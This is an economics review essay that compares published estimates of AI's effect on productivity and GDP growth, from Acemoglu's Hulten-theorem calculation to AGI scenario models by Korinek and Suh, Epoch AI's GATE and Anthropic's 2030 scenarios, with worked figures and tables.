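The calculation rests on Hulten's theorem, a result from 1978 about how improvements in one part of an economy add up. If a task becomes slightly cheaper to do, the productivity of the whole economy rises by the saving multiplied by the task's share of GDP. For example, if bookkeeping makes up 2 percent of GDP and its cost falls by 10 percent, TFP rises by 0.2 percent. Adding up all tasks gives

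d ln TFP = ∫ χ(z) π(z) dz

where χ(z) is the share of GDP that comes from task z and π(z) is the proportional cost saving in that task. With an average saving across the affected tasks, this becomes a simple product: the share of GDP that AI affects, times the average saving.

The theorem is simple because it leaves out knock-on effects. In a competitive economy, firms already use workers and machines where they are worth most, so moving a few of them after a small change gains almost nothing.

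Acemoglu needed four numbers to apply it.

| Input | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Work that AI could affect, weighted by wages | 20% | Ratings by the AI model GPT-4 of about 19,000 work tasks |
| Part of that work where using AI pays within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision, the use of AI to interpret images |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | The average of two experiments, in which AI made people 40 percent faster at writing and 14 percent faster at customer service |
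| Labour's share of costs in the affected work | 53.5% | US industry accounts |

Multiplying the first two numbers gives the share of GDP affected, 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6 percent. Multiplying the other two gives the saving in total costs, 0.27 × 0.535 = 14.4 percent. The product of 0.046 and 0.144 is 0.0066, or 0.66 percent. The draft's higher figure came from a labour share of 57 percent.

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 percent is probably too high, because the experiments involved tasks that are easy for AI to learn. A good standard letter is easy to recognise, but diagnosing a patient depends on context, and it may take years to find out whether the decision was right. He classed about 27 percent of the affected work as hard in this sense and assumed that AI would save only 7 percent of its labour costs. This assumption, which he acknowledges is a guess, lowers the total to 0.53 percent. GDP would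 rise by more than TFP, since firms would also invest in new equipment. If investment grows in line with productivity, a 0.66 percent rise in TFP becomes a 1.16 percent rise in GDP.

These numbers rest on evidence from an early stage of AI. The writing experiment used the version of ChatGPT available in early 2023. The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision, and Acemoglu applied it to all AI because he had no better source. He also tested what would happen if the cost of computer vision fell by 10 percent a year. Using AI might then be profitable in 30 percent of the affected work, and TFP would rise by about 0.9 percent. Adding an experiment in which programmers worked 56 percent faster has a similar effect.

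Acemoglu comes closest to stating a timeline when he explains that he left out AI's effect on scientific research because he considered large AI-driven scientific advances unlikely within ten years. AI's results in mathematics have made this look too cautious for that field, though a proof does not raise economic output until somebody finds a use for it.

### What happens with larger inputs

Someone who expected AI to approach AGI within ten years would choose very different numbers. Suppose AI could affect 50 percent of the economy, firms used it for 80 percent of that work, and it cut that work's total cost by 40 percent. The product is 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.40, or 16 percent, which is 24 times Acemoglu's result and amounts to about 1.5 percent a year. These inputs are illustrative, not anyone's forecast, but they show that the formula can also produce large effects.

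The formula is unreliable for changes this large because the theorem is exact only for tiny ones. The formula keeps each task's share of GDP fixed, but a large fall in a task's cost changes how much people spend on it and where they work. How the shares change depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The table compares the simple product with the exact answer in a basic model where all tasks have the same elasticity and wages are the only cost.

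| Change | Simple product | Exact, elasticity of one half | Exact, elasticity of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% of the economy becomes 14.4% cheaper (Acemoglu) | 0.66% | 0.69% | 0.72% |
| 40% becomes 40% cheaper (the illustration) | 16% | 21% | 23% |
| 40% becomes 99% cheaper | 40% | 144% | 531% |

The approximation works well for Acemoglu's inputs and tolerably for the illustration. It fails when AI makes a large part of the economy almost free, as AGI might, because the answer then depends mostly on the elasticity, which the simple product leaves out. The estimated gain can also never exceed a doubling of TFP, even if AI did all the work in the economy for nothing, because neither the share of the economy nor the saving can exceed 100 percent. Economists who want to study AGI therefore need a different model.

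### Why other estimates are higher

Several comparable estimates are higher. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) uses Acemoglu's formula with a different reading of the evidence. *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) gives an estimate made for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues, 2023), from the bank Goldman Sachs, uses a different method. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) adapts Acemoglu's approach for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania.

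| Estimate | Work AI could affect | Part where firms use it | Saving | Extra growth per year | Does AI improve after the estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% of labour costs | 0.07 points of TFP | Not in the main estimate |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% of labour costs | 0.68 points of TFP | It becomes cheaper, but no more capable |
| Filippucci and colleagues (OECD) | Varies by sector and scenario | Varies by scenario | 30% in the baseline | 0.25–0.6 points of TFP | In some scenarios |
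| Hatzius and colleagues (Goldman Sachs) | 25% | Adoption spread over ten years | Taken from studies of firms that adopted earlier AI | 1.5 points of labour productivity | In alternative scenarios |
| Arnon (Penn Wharton) | 40% | 23%, rising later | 25% of labour costs, rising to 40% | About 0.15 points of TFP to 2035 | Yes, gradually |

The Goldman Sachs figure is not directly comparable with the others because it measures output per worker, which also rises when firms buy more equipment. Filippucci and colleagues' range of 0.25–0.6 points of TFP is equivalent to 0.4–0.9 points of labour productivity. By the same conversion, Goldman's 1.5 points would be about one point of TFP.

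Aghion and Bunel's result is ten times Acemoglu's, but optimism about future AI explains only part of the difference. Their estimate of the work AI could affect is three times as high, mainly because they rely on a study that looked at the abilities each job requires instead of its tasks. Their estimate of the saving from AI is about one and a half times as high, since they include the programming experiment and use a later, larger gain in customer service. The remaining factor of about two comes from expected technical progress. Aghion and Bunel object that the 23 percent figure is based on AI getting no cheaper for a decade. If computing costs keep falling by 22 percent a year, using AI would pay in about half of the affected work. Their full range runs from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, and the low end, which uses the lowest value for every input, matches Acemoglu's result.

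Arnon's estimate of the work AI could affect is twice Acemoglu's, even though both use the same ratings. The original researchers sorted tasks into five categories, scored 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Acemoglu took a score of 0.5 to mean that AI could do half of a task, and excluded those tasks. According to Arnon, the researchers gave that score when AI could do between 50 and 90 percent of a task. Including those tasks, and giving more weight to those scored 0.75, raises the estimate from 20 to 40 percent of GDP. The effect is about as large as that of a decade of falling computer prices in Aghion and Bunel's estimate.

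Hatzius and colleagues show most clearly how much depends on AI's assumed abilities, which affect their estimate more than the speed of adoption or the number of workers who lose their jobs. They used a US government database that rates the difficulty of work on a seven-point scale, and assumed that AI could manage up to level 4, such as working out the interest cost of financing a new building. If AI could reach only level 2, such as skimming a short article for its main point, it would add 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. If it reached level 6, such as analysing the cost of medical care in every American hospital, it would add 2.9 points.

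The Goldman estimate also has no fixed start date. Its ten-year period begins when about half of businesses have adopted generative AI. Electric motors and personal computers took roughly 20 years to reach that level of adoption. Only a quarter of American businesses were using AI in late 2026, so the period has not begun. Some news reports wrongly present the 1.5 points as a forecast for the 2020s.

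Filippucci and colleagues at the OECD model knock-on effects more fully than the others. Cheaper legal or financial services reduce costs for the firms that buy them, which adds to the gain. But the OECD economists find that the total gain can be noticeably smaller if AI helps only a few sectors, because people may soon have all they want from those sectors and spend more of their income on work that AI has not made cheaper. The gain would be larger if AI worked with robots and so helped with manual work too.

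### AI as a one-time shock

Tom Cunningham, the METR economist who helped organise the July 2026 open letter, criticises this kind of estimate for treating AI as a one-time shock. Forecasters take a technology with fixed abilities, calculate how much it will save, and spread the gain over the years firms need to adopt it. They assume growth then returns to normal. But AI companies release better models every few months, so a firm that finishes adopting one generation may already have another to adopt.

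Aghion and Bunel write that AI's boost to the production of goods and services will end once the whole economy has adopted it. They think AI might also raise growth permanently by helping people find new ideas, but they leave that effect out of their estimates because it is hard to measure.

Arnon's projection is less static because it lets both the savings and the range of profitable uses grow, but AI's contribution still fades, peaking at about 0.2 points a year in the early 2030s and eventually falling below 0.04 points. Arnon projects that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, nearly 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075. The median LEAP expert expects AGI in 2050, if it comes this century. If both forecasts were right, a technology able to outperform strong professionals in every office job would add almost nothing to output for 25 years. Arnon's projection makes much more sense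 as a forecast for a world without AGI, and Arnon warns that new developments in AI could change it significantly.

The largest differences between published estimates also come from different assumptions about whether AI keeps improving. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 estimates from March 2023 to September 2025. Twelve are below 3 percentage points of extra growth a year. The other two, 18 and 30 points, come from models in which AI goes on to automate most or all work.

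The low estimates are also not fully independent of one another. Economists writing for the European Central Bank's annual forum and economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) both adapted Acemoglu's method. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, assumed extra productivity growth of 1.5 percentage points partly because Goldman Sachs had estimated it. Such papers may agree only because they share a method or an input.

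A comparison in the blog post *AI Economics* (2026) suggests that the inputs can quickly go out of date. In January 2026, Anthropic estimated AI's effect on productivity from the tasks people were using its model Claude to do. These tasks made up 18 to 20 percent of the national wage bill, almost the same share as Acemoglu's. But Anthropic's data from late 2025 implied that people worked 9 to 12 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.2 to 1.6 times in the earlier experiments. The company estimated that AI would add 1.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth, or 0.7 to 1.2 points after allowing for failed tasks and new bottlenecks.

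Better AI is only one reason for this gap. Anthropic did not reduce its figure to allow for unprofitable uses because, it argued, people who already use Claude for a task must find it worthwhile. Dropping that adjustment, the 23 percent, from Acemoglu's calculation would raise his result to about 0.29 points a year. Most of the remaining gap presumably comes from Anthropic's larger estimates of time savings. These are weaker evidence than an experiment because people choose to use AI where they expect it to help most, and Anthropic has an interest in a high figure.

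### The case for using observed abilities

Economists have good reasons to start with existing AI. They can measure how much time a current tool saves by giving it to some workers and not others, but they can't run that experiment on a model that doesn't exist yet. Estimates based on future abilities would depend on the economist's guess about AI progress, and readers would find it harder to tell the evidence from the guesswork. Acemoglu presents his framework as a way to constrain such guesses.

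Slow adoption strengthens the case for leaving AGI out of near-term estimates. If firms need a decade to reorganise around a new technology, most of the gains over the next ten years will come from tools that already exist or soon will. Acemoglu cites research suggesting that productivity may stay flat for 20 years after a major digital technology appears, because firms first have to pay for the changes. The small effect of AI on American output so far is consistent with such a delay.

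The IMF economists, who estimated that AI would raise productivity in Europe by about 1 percent, chose a more cautious time horizon. According to Cunningham, they looked only five years ahead because the method cannot capture longer-term transformation. This seems wise, since a tool tested in 2023 is a fair guide to what firms will be using in 2026 but a poor one to what they could be using in 2034.

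The defence also does not justify calling the result an upper limit. Acemoglu writes that gains "should be no more than" 0.66 percent, and he thinks this is too high because investment is slow, reorganising firms is costly and many tasks are difficult. Those are reasons why existing AI might achieve less. Better AI would increase the gains, but he leaves it out except in the calculation with cheaper computing. His figure is a plausible estimate for the AI of 2023, but it could be a limit on AI's effect by 2034 only if AI had nearly stopped improving.

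The OECD's later work gives an unusually direct reason for leaving AGI out. In *AI Meets Trade*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026) accept that growth would be faster and accelerating if AI matched people in all cognitive tasks, but they cite an OECD assessment that current AI is still far from doing so. Their central estimate is that AI will add between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in income per person over the next decade, depending on the country. But the assessment covers AI only as it was when they wrote, and they would need a forecast of AI progress to judge how far it will be from AGI at the end of that decade.

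OECD economists also raised their estimates as new data arrived. In 2024 they expected AI to add 0.4 to 0.9 points a year to American labour productivity. A year later, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* gave 0.4 to 1.3 points for countries such as the United States and Britain. The economists had updated their estimates of how quickly firms would adopt AI, so the increase does not show that they had changed their view of its abilities.

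### Official forecasts

Governments and central banks mostly build small AI effects into their baseline forecasts and consider larger ones separately, if at all. The clearest example is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget forecasts for the US Congress. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) report in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that the CBO's projections assume AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the nonfarm business sector over the coming decade. That sector is about three-quarters of the economy, so the direct effect on the whole economy is about 0.075 points a year, almost the same as Acemoglu's estimate. The CBO's projections run for 30 years, but it has not published what it assumes about AI after the first ten.

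This assumption strongly affects projections of the national debt. The CBO projects that federal debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. Dynan and colleagues calculate that an extra 0.5 percentage points of annual TFP growth would make GDP 16 percent higher by then and debt lower by 39 percent of GDP, about half of the projected increase. They doubt that the whole improvement would last, because Congress would probably spend some of the gains.

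Even the most dramatic scenario from Dynan and colleagues is mild by the standards of AGI forecasts. In it, TFP grows by one extra percentage point a year, the number of workers falls by 6 percent, and all the additional income goes to wealthy owners of capital. They consider the probabilities of their scenarios exceedingly difficult to estimate and give none.

Goldman Sachs is not an official forecaster, but its estimates show how far a baseline can differ from a headline figure. In March 2023 its economists left AI out of their main forecast because its abilities and timing were too uncertain. They added it in October, as Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman Lifts US Long-Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost* (2023) reported, but expected it to add only 0.1 percentage points to American growth in 2027 and 0.4 points in 2034. The 2034 figure is about a quarter of the 1.5 points in their earlier study,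 mostly because a baseline requires an assumption about when adoption will happen.

The Federal Reserve and the IMF can largely avoid the question of AGI because their regular forecasts cover short periods. Federal Reserve policymakers forecast growth for the next few years and give one longer-run rate, with no separate figure for AI. The IMF's main forecasts extend about five years. An official who expected AGI in 2035 could therefore publish the same numbers as one who did not expect it at all. A baseline forecast also describes a central path, so a forecaster who saw a 10 percent chance of AGI within five years might leave it unchanged.

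The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas made a rare exception in 2025, when it included a "singularity", in which machines overtake human intelligence, in a chart of possible paths for American living standards. On one path, AI raises growth slightly for a decade. Two other paths show a singularity. In one, machines end scarcity and income per person soars, while in the other they wipe out humanity and income falls to zero. The bank's economists saw little evidence for giving either of these two paths much weight.

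## Models that take the date of AGI as an input

Economists study AGI itself with models in which machines can eventually do all human work. These models rarely predict when that will happen. The economist usually chooses a date, or a speed of automation that implies one, and works out the effects on output and wages. A forecast of 18 or 30 percent annual growth from such a model is therefore conditional on the date, and its usefulness depends partly on where the date came from.

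### How a date becomes a path for output and wages

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, define AGI as AI that can perform every task people can. They divide work into tasks far smaller than the entries in a job description. Teaching an economics course, for example, includes recalling a theory, preparing a slide and noticing that a student looks confused. They rank these tasks by complexity, and their preferred measure is the computing power a machine needs. Adding up a spreadsheet takes almost no computing power, while walking over rough ground, which people find easy, takes a great deal.

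At any given time, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity and none above it. This frontier rises exponentially, as computing power has done for decades. Whether it ever passes the last human task depends on how complex human work can be:

- If complexity has no upper limit, some tasks always remain beyond machines and AGI never arrives.
- If complexity has a limit, perhaps because the brain's own computing capacity is finite, the frontier reaches it on a definite date and machines can then do everything.

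Korinek and Suh choose the number of years until AGI rather than estimating it from data on computers or brains. They then set the complexity of the hardest task so that the frontier reaches it exactly then. They chose 20 years and 5 years because the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away, which would be 2028 to 2043. A later paper, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), starts the 20-year scenario in 2025, so full automation comes in 2045.

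The next step is to turn automation into output. With the elasticity of substitution of 0.5 that Korinek and Suh use, and while workers are still scarce, their production function simplifies to

Y = A ÷ [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L]

where Φ is the share of tasks machines can do, K is the stock of machines and other capital, L is the number of workers and A is a fixed level of productivity. At the start, machines can do 61 percent of tasks and workers receive 66 percent of income. Households then decide each year how much to consume and how much to invest in new machines.

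| Scenario | Automation | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, so AGI never arrives | Grows about 2% a year | Rise roughly in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | Complete after 20 years | Growth reaches 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Complete after 5 years | Growth takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
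| Bout of automation | Fast at first, but a long tail of human tasks remains | Grows with wages after the recovery | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The 18 percent growth rate does not depend on the date of AGI. Once machines can do everything, long-run growth equals (A − ρ − δ) ÷ η, where A is the yearly output from each dollar of machinery without any workers, ρ is how much households discount the future, δ is how fast machines wear out and η is how strongly people prefer steady consumption. Korinek and Suh's values give (0.50 − 0.04 − 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.18. The most important value is A, which they set so that $100 of machinery produces $50 of output a year. If it produced only $30, growth would be 8 percent. Korinek and Suh describe their values as standard, but A is hard to check because nobody has observed an economy that runs on machines alone.

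### Why wages rise before they fall

Automation can raise wages by letting firms use their machines for more tasks, which increases output and makes the remaining human work more valuable. But it also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which pushes wages down because an extra worker adds less output. If the number of machines stayed the same, wages would first rise and then fall as automation progressed.

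In Korinek and Suh's simulations, the economy has already passed that peak. Their formula implies that, with the initial stock of machines, wages would be highest if machines could do 58 percent of tasks, and machines can already do 61 percent. Wages still rise for a while in the 20-year scenario because households build more machines, which makes workers scarce again. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. The table, calculated from the paper's formula and starting values, shows how many machines the economy would need to keep wages at their starting level.

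| Share of tasks machines can do | Reached in the 20-year scenario | Reached in the 5-year scenario | Machines needed (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | Start | Start | 1 |
| 70% | Year 4.7 | Year 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 80% | Year 9.8 | Year 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 90% | Year 14.9 | Year 3.7 | 3.5 |
| 95% | Year 17.4 | Year 4.4 | 7.2 |
| 100% | Year 20 | Year 5 | No number is enough |

An economy might build 1.8 times as many machines in ten years, but is unlikely to in two and a half. An earlier date for AGI therefore makes wages fall sooner and shortens the period in which they rise. Once machines can do everything, a worker earns only what a machine could produce instead, which is 0.5 units a year. That is almost two-thirds less than the starting wage of about 1.4 units.

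Households in this model own the machines and supply the labour, so their total income rises sharply even as their wages collapse. In a real economy, people with few savings would have little income beyond the lower wage. Korinek and Suh's main model also assumes that people can keep building machines indefinitely. When they give a scarce resource such as minerals a 10 percent share of output, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario.

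Fast automation can raise wages a lot as long as some tasks always remain for people. With the paper's parameter values and no limit on how complex tasks can be, long-run wage growth is twice the rate at which machines take over the remaining human tasks, up to a rate of 9 percent a year. Above that rate, wage growth slows, and above 18 percent wages eventually collapse. Korinek and Suh also consider a government that reserves some tasks for people. If the government began to slow automation this way around year 14 of the 20-year scenario, wages would keep growing, but the economy would eventually produce only a tiny fraction of what it otherwise could.

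### What a ten-year delay changes

Korinek and Suh's growth rates can show how much the date of AGI affects later output. Suppose an economy grows by 2 percent a year until AGI arrives and by 18 percent a year afterwards. If AGI arrives in 2040, output in 2060 will be 1.02¹⁴ × 1.18²⁰, or about 36 times its 2026 level. If AGI arrives in 2050, output in 2060 will be 1.02²⁴ × 1.18¹⁰, or about 8.4 times its 2026 level. The ten-year delay reduces output in 2060 by more than three-quarters.

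The ratio between the two results is (1.18 ÷ 1.02)¹⁰, or 4.3, and it stays the same in every later year because both economies are then growing at 18 percent. But the sudden jump in growth is unrealistic, since automation would raise output before it was complete. In the second row of the table, growth climbs steadily from 2 percent in 2026 to 18 percent when AGI arrives. In the third, it jumps to only 3.5 percent, the growth that Karger and colleagues' median economist expected in the late 2040s if AI progressed rapidly.

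| Growth assumption | Output in 2060 if AGI arrives in 2040 (2026 = 1) | Output in 2060 if AGI arrives in 2050 (2026 = 1) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps from 2% to 18% at AGI | 36 | 8.4 | 4.3 |
| Climbs steadily to 18% at AGI | 103 | 50 | 2.0 |
| Jumps from 2% to 3.5% at AGI | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Stays at 2% because AGI never arrives | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The date matters very little to someone who expects AGI to boost growth modestly, but a great deal if they expect it to transform growth. Even in the first row, a ten-year delay changes the result less than the choice of growth rate does. If AGI arrives in 2040, the result is almost 14 times as large with 18 percent growth as with 3.5 percent.

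Using a single date can also mislead when the date is uncertain. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2040 or 2050, and annual growth jumps to 18 percent when it does. Average output in 2060 is about 22 times its 2026 level, while a model that assumed AGI in 2045 would give about 17 times. Early dates raise the average more than late ones lower it, because growth has longer to compound. Putting a panel's median date into such a model therefore gives a lower figure than averaging over all the dates the panel considers possible.

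### GATE: a date that depends on investment

Epoch AI built a model in which the date of AGI depends on how much the world spends on computing. *GATE* (2025) describes this Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, where "endogenous" means that the equations determine a quantity instead of taking it as given. The model repeats the following cycle:

1. The world spends part of its output on chips, data centres and research, which makes hardware cheaper and algorithms more efficient. Epoch AI combines the two improvements in a measure called effective compute. If a dollar buys H operations a year and better algorithms make each operation worth S of the old ones, a unit of effective compute costs 1 ÷ (H × S) dollars.
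2. Developers use some of this computing power to train AI. More training allows AI to do more kinds of task.
3. They use the rest to run copies of the AI as "digital workers". Extra computing at this stage can partly replace training. For example, an AI trained with 10³⁰ operations might use 100 times as much computing on a hard task and do as well as one trained with 10³¹.
4. Digital workers, people, machines and natural resources produce output, and part of it pays for more chips and research.

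Users of the model must still supply an assumption that works much like a timeline, which is how much effective compute AI would need to do every task. A higher figure makes full automation harder to reach. Epoch AI also assumes that AI can learn any task given enough computing power and better algorithms, so by default the model leaves open only when AGI will arrive.

When Epoch AI announced the model in March 2025, it reported that AI in the model learns most tasks within two decades, even under cautious assumptions about research. During that period, the world economy grows at 2 to 20 times its usual rate of about 3 percent a year. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the default settings, growth can pass 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. It passes 30 percent, the usual threshold for explosive growth, when AI can do between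 50 and 70 percent of tasks.

Growth accelerates so early because a country can add digital workers by building another data centre in a year or two, while raising more human workers takes decades. The default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so human tasks limit output, but not enough to stop the acceleration.

Andrei Potlogea, an economist at the University of Edinburgh, and Anson Ho of Epoch AI worked on GATE but do not believe its default path, in which the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027. They call that growth "extremely unlikely" and say the model can give qualitative insights but not precise predictions. Epoch AI likewise tells users that the results are conditional forecasts and do not represent its own view of the future.

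GATE's investment figures are a particular reason to doubt its timeline. The model calculates that the world should have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, or 24 percent of world output. According to Epoch AI's announcement, spending 10 percent of world output on computing would have been about 50 times the actual level, so 24 percent would have been roughly 120 times that level. Investment drives automation, so if the model greatly overstates how much people will invest, it probably also makes AGI arrive too soon.

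Part of the explanation is that an imaginary planner makes all the decisions. The planner knows the future and invests whatever will maximise households' consumption over their lifetimes. Real investors don't know whether AI will be able to do most work, and they would receive only part of the benefit. Potlogea and Ho added three restraints to make the model more realistic:

- AI developers capture only a fraction of the value of their research and so invest less in it.
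- Investors think there is a 50 percent chance that AI will never do more than 30 percent of tasks.
- Workers who lose their jobs to AI never find other work.

With all three restraints, growth is still 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation. But the first two reduce initial investment only from 24 to 15 percent of world output, so they leave most of the discrepancy unexplained.

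Potlogea and Ho conclude that economists should not be confident that explosive growth is either impossible or certain. That is reasonable, but the model's results under different settings all rest on the same central assumptions, so they are not independent evidence. One assumption is that software can replace people in any task, including physical ones, without robots. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI and recommended publishing it, points out another, which is that the model fixes how well people and AI complement each other. AI that begins by helping experienced workers may later supervise or replace them, and he suspects that letting this relationship change could overturn many of the model's qualitative predictions.

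### The 2030 scenarios from Anthropic

The model that Korinek and colleagues published in September 2026 covers only the period to 2030 and contains no date for AGI. Its users instead choose how far AI has advanced and spread by then. Output again comes from many tasks with an elasticity of 0.5, which gives

Y = 1 ÷ Σ (ωᵢ² ÷ yᵢ)

where yᵢ is the amount of task i that people or machines perform and ωᵢ is its initial share of spending. Korinek and colleagues treat a contract that AI reviews and one that a lawyer reviews as two different inputs, with the same low elasticity between them. That is a strong assumption, since many clients would accept either, and it probably makes the estimated gains smaller.

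The three scenarios combine five inputs about AI, as shown below. The first row gives the share of human work, weighted by pay, that AI could help with or take over.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs for 2030** | | | |
| Work AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Part of that work where people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
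| Part of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 that AI takes over | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Office workers' wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
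| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The effect on productivity follows almost directly from the first three inputs, through the same theorem that Acemoglu used. In the substantial scenario, TFP rises by roughly 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or 3.2 percent, where 0.6 is labour's share of income and 0.45 is the natural logarithm of the 1.57-fold productivity gain. In the modest scenario, it rises by about 0.7 percent, close to Acemoglu's figure for a full decade. GDP rises more than TFP because firms also buy more machines.

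The results depend nearly as much on how easily the economy can add machines as on the five inputs. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent increase in its rental price. If capital grew by only 1 percent, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21 percent higher than without AI, instead of 32 percent higher, and the average wage would be 9 percent lower, instead of 10 percent higher.

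### The timelines inside the scenarios

The scenarios imply very different dates for AI that can help with nearly all office work. Korinek and colleagues assume that the share of work AI can affect follows an S-shaped curve, starting at 14 percent in mid-2026 and levelling off at 62 percent, the share of workers in office and professional jobs. Their projections stop in 2030, but if the curves are extended, AI would be able to affect 90 percent of office and professional work by about 2031 in the extreme scenario, 2037 in the substantial one and 2051 in the modest one.

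AGI would come later than this, because AI can affect a task without being able to do it as well as a professional. Progress in the modest scenario is therefore too slow for a reader who accepts the LEAP experts' median date of 2050. The extreme scenario is the relevant one for readers who accept the AI companies' dates. *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's website where readers can change the inputs, says that scenario would probably require AI that improves itself.

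Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios, so nobody can average them into a forecast. The scenarios also leave out robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030. The omission helps explain why average wages rise in all three scenarios but collapse in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios. If robots can't do the work of builders, electricians and care workers, those workers become more valuable as AI makes everything else cheaper.

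Anthropic, which published the model, sells AI, and the starting figure of 14 percent comes from records of how people use its AI, Claude. But the company's scenarios include one in which AI barely matters, and it sought comments from outside economists, among them Acemoglu, without asking them to endorse the results. Anthropic's website lists several of their objections. Some thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. More than one argued that AI might speed up research far more than the model allows.

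Economic data cannot yet show which scenario is closest to reality, because the scenarios hardly differ until after 2027. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two would reveal how fast AI's abilities, use and productivity gains were growing (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*).

### What the public's answers imply

Korinek and colleagues also ran the model with the expectations of ordinary Americans. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. It asked which of eight tasks AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, and whether it would work alone. It also asked how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation, which is not one of the five AI inputs. Morning Consult did not ask how many new human tasks AI would create, so the researchers used the substantial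 scenario's figure for every respondent.

The median respondent expected AI to master six of the eight tasks by 2030, but thought people would use it for only 40 percent of the work it could do. The median respondent also expected AI to cut the time for a suitable task by about a third and to work alone about half the time, and expected displaced workers to spend about eight months looking for work. With the survey answers as inputs, the model produces a median GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI and growth of 5.3 percent a year, close to the substantial scenario.

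Respondents never gave a growth forecast, so the survey does not show that Americans expect the economy to grow by 5 percent. If asked directly, they might well have given a much lower number, as economists did. Their answers also varied widely. About 30 percent thought AI would save no time on tasks suited to it, while 49 percent thought it would at least halve the time. The middle half of the GDP results runs from 3 to 19 percent. These results cover only the 3,259 people who answered all five questions. The others skipped a question or said they were not sure, and their expectations might have produced a different result.

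## Why many economists expect moderate growth even with AGI

Growth reaches 18 percent a year in Korinek and Suh's model because machines eventually do all human work. Many economists accept this reasoning but expect moderate growth, because they think some essential human work will remain a bottleneck for decades after AI can do most office tasks. Economists who find explosive growth plausible reply that AGI could remove bottlenecks much faster than earlier technologies did.

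### How growth could explode

Adding machines to an ordinary economy brings smaller and smaller gains, because there are fewer workers to run each one. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, the gains stop shrinking. Twice as many machines produce twice as much, and part of that output pays for more machines.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two kinds of growth explosion:

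- In a Type I explosion, the growth rate keeps rising but is finite at every date. This happens if machines make all goods while technology continues to improve.
- In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a definite date. This can happen if machines also do the research.

No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so a Type II result means that growth accelerates until it reaches a limit that isn't in the model. Trammell and Korinek's survey of the theory, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, also describes milder possibilities, in which AI raises growth permanently without an explosion, as the Industrial Revolution did, or even lowers it.

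Automated research is powerful because any number of people can use an idea at once. A better engine design can improve every truck, while a second truck helps only the firm that owns it. If more machines produce more ideas, and ideas make all machines more productive, doubling the number of machines more than doubles output.

Aghion and colleagues derive a condition for a Type II explosion when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one. Suppose machines do a share *a* of the tasks in production and a share *r* of the tasks in research, and a 1 percent increase in ideas raises output by 1 percent. Growth explodes if

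r ÷ [(1 − a) × (1 − φ)] > 1

where φ is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier and negative if they make them harder. The table shows how much automation this requires if machines do the same share of tasks in production and research.

| Effect of past discoveries on new ones | φ | Share of tasks machines must do |
|---|---|---|
| Make them easier | 0.5 | More than 33% |
| None | 0 | More than 50% |
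| Make them much harder | −2 | More than 75% |

Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) takes the value of −2 from earlier research, so that value is probably the most realistic of the three. If machines did all the research but people still made all the goods, growth would explode only if φ were above zero. If machines also did nearly all the production, 1 − a would be close to zero, and growth would explode no matter how hard new ideas became to find. AEI's *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction* quotes Charles Jones making a similar point about replacing all labour in both production and research.

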